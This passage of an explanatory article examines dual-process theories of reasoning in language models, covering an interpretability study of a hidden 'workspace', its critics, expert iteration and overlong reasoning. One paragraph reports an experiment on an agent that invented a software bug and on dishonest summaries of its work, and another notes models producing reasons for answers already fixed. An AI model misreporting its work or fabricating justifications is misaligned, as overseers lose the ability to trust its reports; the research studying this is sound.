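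Examples also improved immediate answers. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved none of the puzzles about prices without examples, but about 78% after seeing 30 worked answers in the prompt. All these puzzles can be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result, so the model had to pick up only one shortcut. Still, a model can immediately give the right answer to a puzzle that most people need to stop and think about.

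Users of current models can often set the reasoning effort anywhere from none to high. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), more reasoning can reduce biases, especially those that psychologists attribute to System 1. But models still make systematic errors at high effort, and their errors don't always resemble human ones.

| Mark of slow thinking in people | Does it separate a chain of thought from a forward pass? |
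|---|---|
| Many dependent steps | Yes, once there are more steps than the layers can perform |
| Working memory | Partly, since a forward pass can also use hidden states from earlier tokens |
| Hypothetical reasoning | Not in general, since Leela's chess network works out future moves in one pass |
| Slowness | Yes, but a chain of thought is slow only because it consists of many forward passes |
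| Accuracy | Not on questions that the model has learned to answer at once |
| Control over the answer | Not always, since models sometimes justify an answer they have already chosen |

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) accepts that both kinds of thinking come from the same network. It treats immediate responses and short chains of thought as intuition, and long chains as deliberation. But length is a poor sign of deliberation, because a model that recites a long poem runs thousands of forward passes without comparing any options.

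When a model's answer is set before it writes out its reasoning, Mercier and Sperber's theory describes it better than Kahneman's. The steered model that claimed Lionel Messi plays basketball was producing reasons for a conclusion that was already set. Its written reasoning took time but didn't check the default answer.

### A workspace inside the forward pass

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present evidence that language models have something like an internal short-term memory for deliberate reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues had assumed that models have no such memory and can only use their text for such reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues argue that models can report and reason with a small set of their hidden representations, while much other processing runs without them. The term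 "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory in which people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

To find these representations, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to a hidden state affects what the model writes later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t,$$

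where h is a hidden state, t is its position, and t′ is the same position or a later one. They averaged over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If "spider" scores highly, hidden states like this one generally make the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text.

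Each token has its own J-lens vector, and usually only about 25 of these vectors are noticeably active at once. The J-space is the set of hidden states that are sums of a few of these vectors. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of "fight" and "light" in the hidden states, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned rhyme therefore affected the word before it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But this is a single couplet, and because the researchers made the swap at every position, it doesn't show that the model had fixed the rhyme at the line break.

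The same method works on questions with an unspoken step. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the hidden state would work as well. They used a different method to find a representation of the unspoken concept, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed 61% of the answers. Swapping the outside part changed 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

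### What survives without the workspace

If the J-space supports something like Type 2 thinking, the model should still be able to do automatic tasks without it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

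The researchers found a similar result for line length. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens as it did this. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length of a line. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

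They then suppressed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, leaving out vectors for words the model was likely to write next. The results varied widely across 14 tasks.

| Almost unaffected, even by the strongest suppression | Well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unspoken step |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | General knowledge questions without options |
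| Classifying sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The model's performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This suggests that written steps and the J-space, the two places where researchers have looked for slow thinking, can both hold intermediate results.

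The division in the table has other possible explanations. The suppression spared words that were about to come next but could have removed words that the model was preparing for later, which would harm summaries and sonnets more than multiple-choice answers. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that one could define "automatic" as not needing it. Automatic tasks would then survive the suppression by definition.

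Other experimental results match specific features of Type 2 thinking. In one experiment, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it. Suppressing "France" in the early layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the model was told to name a different country, the same suppression made it wrongly name France about five times as often. The early representation seems to help the model hold back a default answer, as System 2 does in people. The workspace also has a limited capacity. After the model read a list of unrelated words, its J-space contained about six of them, with only one or two at any single layer.

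### Criticism of the workspace study

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentators agree that the study found something important but disagree about how closely it resembles a human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, call the study a landmark but point out that the brain keeps a thought active through recurrent loops, which a forward pass lacks. Butlin and three co-authors note that the study didn't find clearly separate modules. Without them, it is less clear what it means for a workspace to broadcast information to the whole system.

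Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results. Nanda's group reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so the experiment didn't show that the model reasoned in two steps. Nanda suggests that the poetry and arithmetic tests may have failed because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. The poetry result also fits earlier findings that open models plan rhymes less than Claude does.

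The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* is more critical. It argues that the J-lens picks out what a model is disposed to write, so the result unsurprisingly concerns reporting. It also notes that Gurnee and colleagues chose the workspace's upper boundary partly after seeing the results, and that an early analysis of open models doesn't show the same sharp division into layers.

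These objections weaken claims about consciousness more than claims about reasoning. The definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" will change the number of legs the model gives, or that the model will continue in Spanish after a swap that makes it report the language as French. There is good evidence for a division between flexible and automatic processing in the Claude models, but it is uncertain how far this extends to other models.

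A workspace could also carry reasoning from one step to the next without text. If slow thinking can happen this way, it doesn't require writing. *J-CoT* (2026) describes a model, built on Qwen3-8B-Base, that reasons this way in J-space. It averaged 53.9% on four tests that included mathematics and programming. The score fell to 50.9% when a newly learned hidden format replaced the J-space, and to 49.5% when the researchers removed the step in which the model reads its earlier J-space thoughts.

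### Slow search as a teacher

Fast and slow processes can also be two stages of learning. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used a slow search to train a fast neural network, which then guided the next search. They called this expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The following example uses invented numbers to show one cycle for a position with three promising moves.

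1. The current network plays against itself, which produces positions to study. In one of them, it gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%.
2. The search explores that position with 10,000 simulated games and concentrates on the moves that do best. It finds a strong reply to A, so it spends 2,000 simulations on A, 7,500 on B and 500 on C.
3. A new network learns to predict these shares. The loss for the position is $-\sum_a \frac{n(a)}{n}\log\pi(a)$, where n(a) is the number of simulations for a move, n is their total and π(a) is the network's probability. The old network's loss is 1.12 nats, and the lowest possible loss is 0.69.
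4. The next search uses the new network. Each move gets a bonus of 100π(a)/(n(a) + 1) on top of its usual score. If the new network has learned the shares exactly, B's bonus starts at 75 instead of 30. It falls to 0.075 after 999 simulations, so the search can still reject B if the results are bad.

The network can become as strong as the search it learned from. Before the full training cycle began, a network trained to imitate a plain search won 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the plain one. The network made the search about twice as slow, but doubling the plain search's simulations would have raised its win rate only to 56%. During the full cycle, later networks comfortably beat earlier searches. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

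*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong moves in one position but its results don't carry over to others, while a network can generalise. AlphaZero learned through a cycle that used both. Here "fast" and "slow" correspond to the network and the search, which researchers can test separately, and the theory's prediction that each improves the other turned out to be right.

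### Turning written reasoning into immediate answers

Language models have no exact equivalent of a search through a board game, but they can be trained on the answers they reach through written reasoning. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions by slower methods, such as rephrasing the question first. They kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, then trained the model to give them without the intermediate text. This worked for several methods, but not for step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems.

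The small transformer that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained on star graphs also learned to perform internally only some of the steps it had learned to write out. Limited depth is one possible reason, because a network can do without the written steps only if its layers can perform them or training finds a shortcut.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that a model can learn to use the content of reflections in its hidden processing without writing them. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score when summarising the work from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the ethical concepts that the training had added to the J-space raised the score to 0.22.

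Expert iteration does more than this kind of training, because the improved network makes the next search better and the cycle can repeat. Reinforcement learning with a checker is closer to expert iteration, because each round of training gives the model better attempts to learn from. But it improves the slow process along with the fast one, since the same network produces both.

### How a model decides how long to think

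Users may set the level of effort, but within that setting a reasoning model usually ends its own reasoning by writing a closing marker. Each forward pass gives this marker a probability, as it does every other token, so a single pass determines whether the slow process continues. De Neys's theory is similar in that intuition determines when deliberation starts.

Writing another m tokens is worthwhile if

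$$V\,(p_{n+m}-p_n)>c\,m,$$

where pₙ is the chance of a correct answer after n tokens, V is the value of a correct answer and c is the cost per token. Suppose V is 1 and 1,000 tokens cost 0.01. It is then worth writing 1,000 more tokens to raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, but not from 96% to 96.5%. A reward that depends only on the final answer sets c to zero. Unless developers also charge for length, training gives the model little reason to stop early.

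Models often think for too long. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that reasoning models kept re-solving simple problems after finding the answer. Boppana and colleagues' results on factual questions fit this too. Gema and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that some models even got worse with longer reasoning on tasks such as simple counting questions with irrelevant details.

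A long chain of thought can also contain too little thinking about any one idea. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often abandoned a promising approach to a mathematics problem too soon. Discouraging them from switching approaches improved their accuracy. The total number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has thought enough.

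A model's ability to reason is different from its tendency to do so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a theory that people differ both in their capacity for deliberate reasoning and in how readily they use it. GPT-3-davinci-003 lacked both, since it didn't write out its reasoning unless told to, and even then failed most of the puzzles. A model that solves a problem only at a higher effort setting may have the ability but stop reasoning too early at the lower one.

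A signal of the model's certainty could improve the decision whether to reason before answering. Xu et al. used probes to get such a signal and let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on some easy questions. This resembles Daw and colleagues' proposal that the brain chooses between systems by how uncertain each one is. But Xu et al. added the rule from outside, so their result doesn't show that models use such a signal themselves.

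### Properties that come apart

In the examples so far, writing out steps, working out consequences and using a workspace don't go together, though they should if fast and slow thinking were two natural kinds in language models.

| Example | Written steps | Compares consequences | Uses a workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a long poem | Yes | No | Probably little |
| Answering how many legs a web-spinning animal has | No | No | Yes |
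| Leela choosing between two lines of play | No | Probably | Unknown |
| An agent rejecting a mail-server setting because it predicts failure | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Melnikoff and Bargh's objection therefore applies to these systems at least as well as to people. If we call a model a "System 2 reasoner" because it writes a lot, we can't infer from the label that the model is accurate, that it searches, or even that what it writes determines its answer.

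The separate properties are more useful. The number of dependent steps helps predict when a model will need to write out intermediate steps. Mistakes are more likely when a model relies on stored values instead of predicting consequences and the goal or the environment has changed since training. Access to a workspace predicts which answers will change when researchers swap one concept for another, at least in the Claude models. The cycle of search and imitation explains how an answer that once took a long search can later come from a single forward pass.
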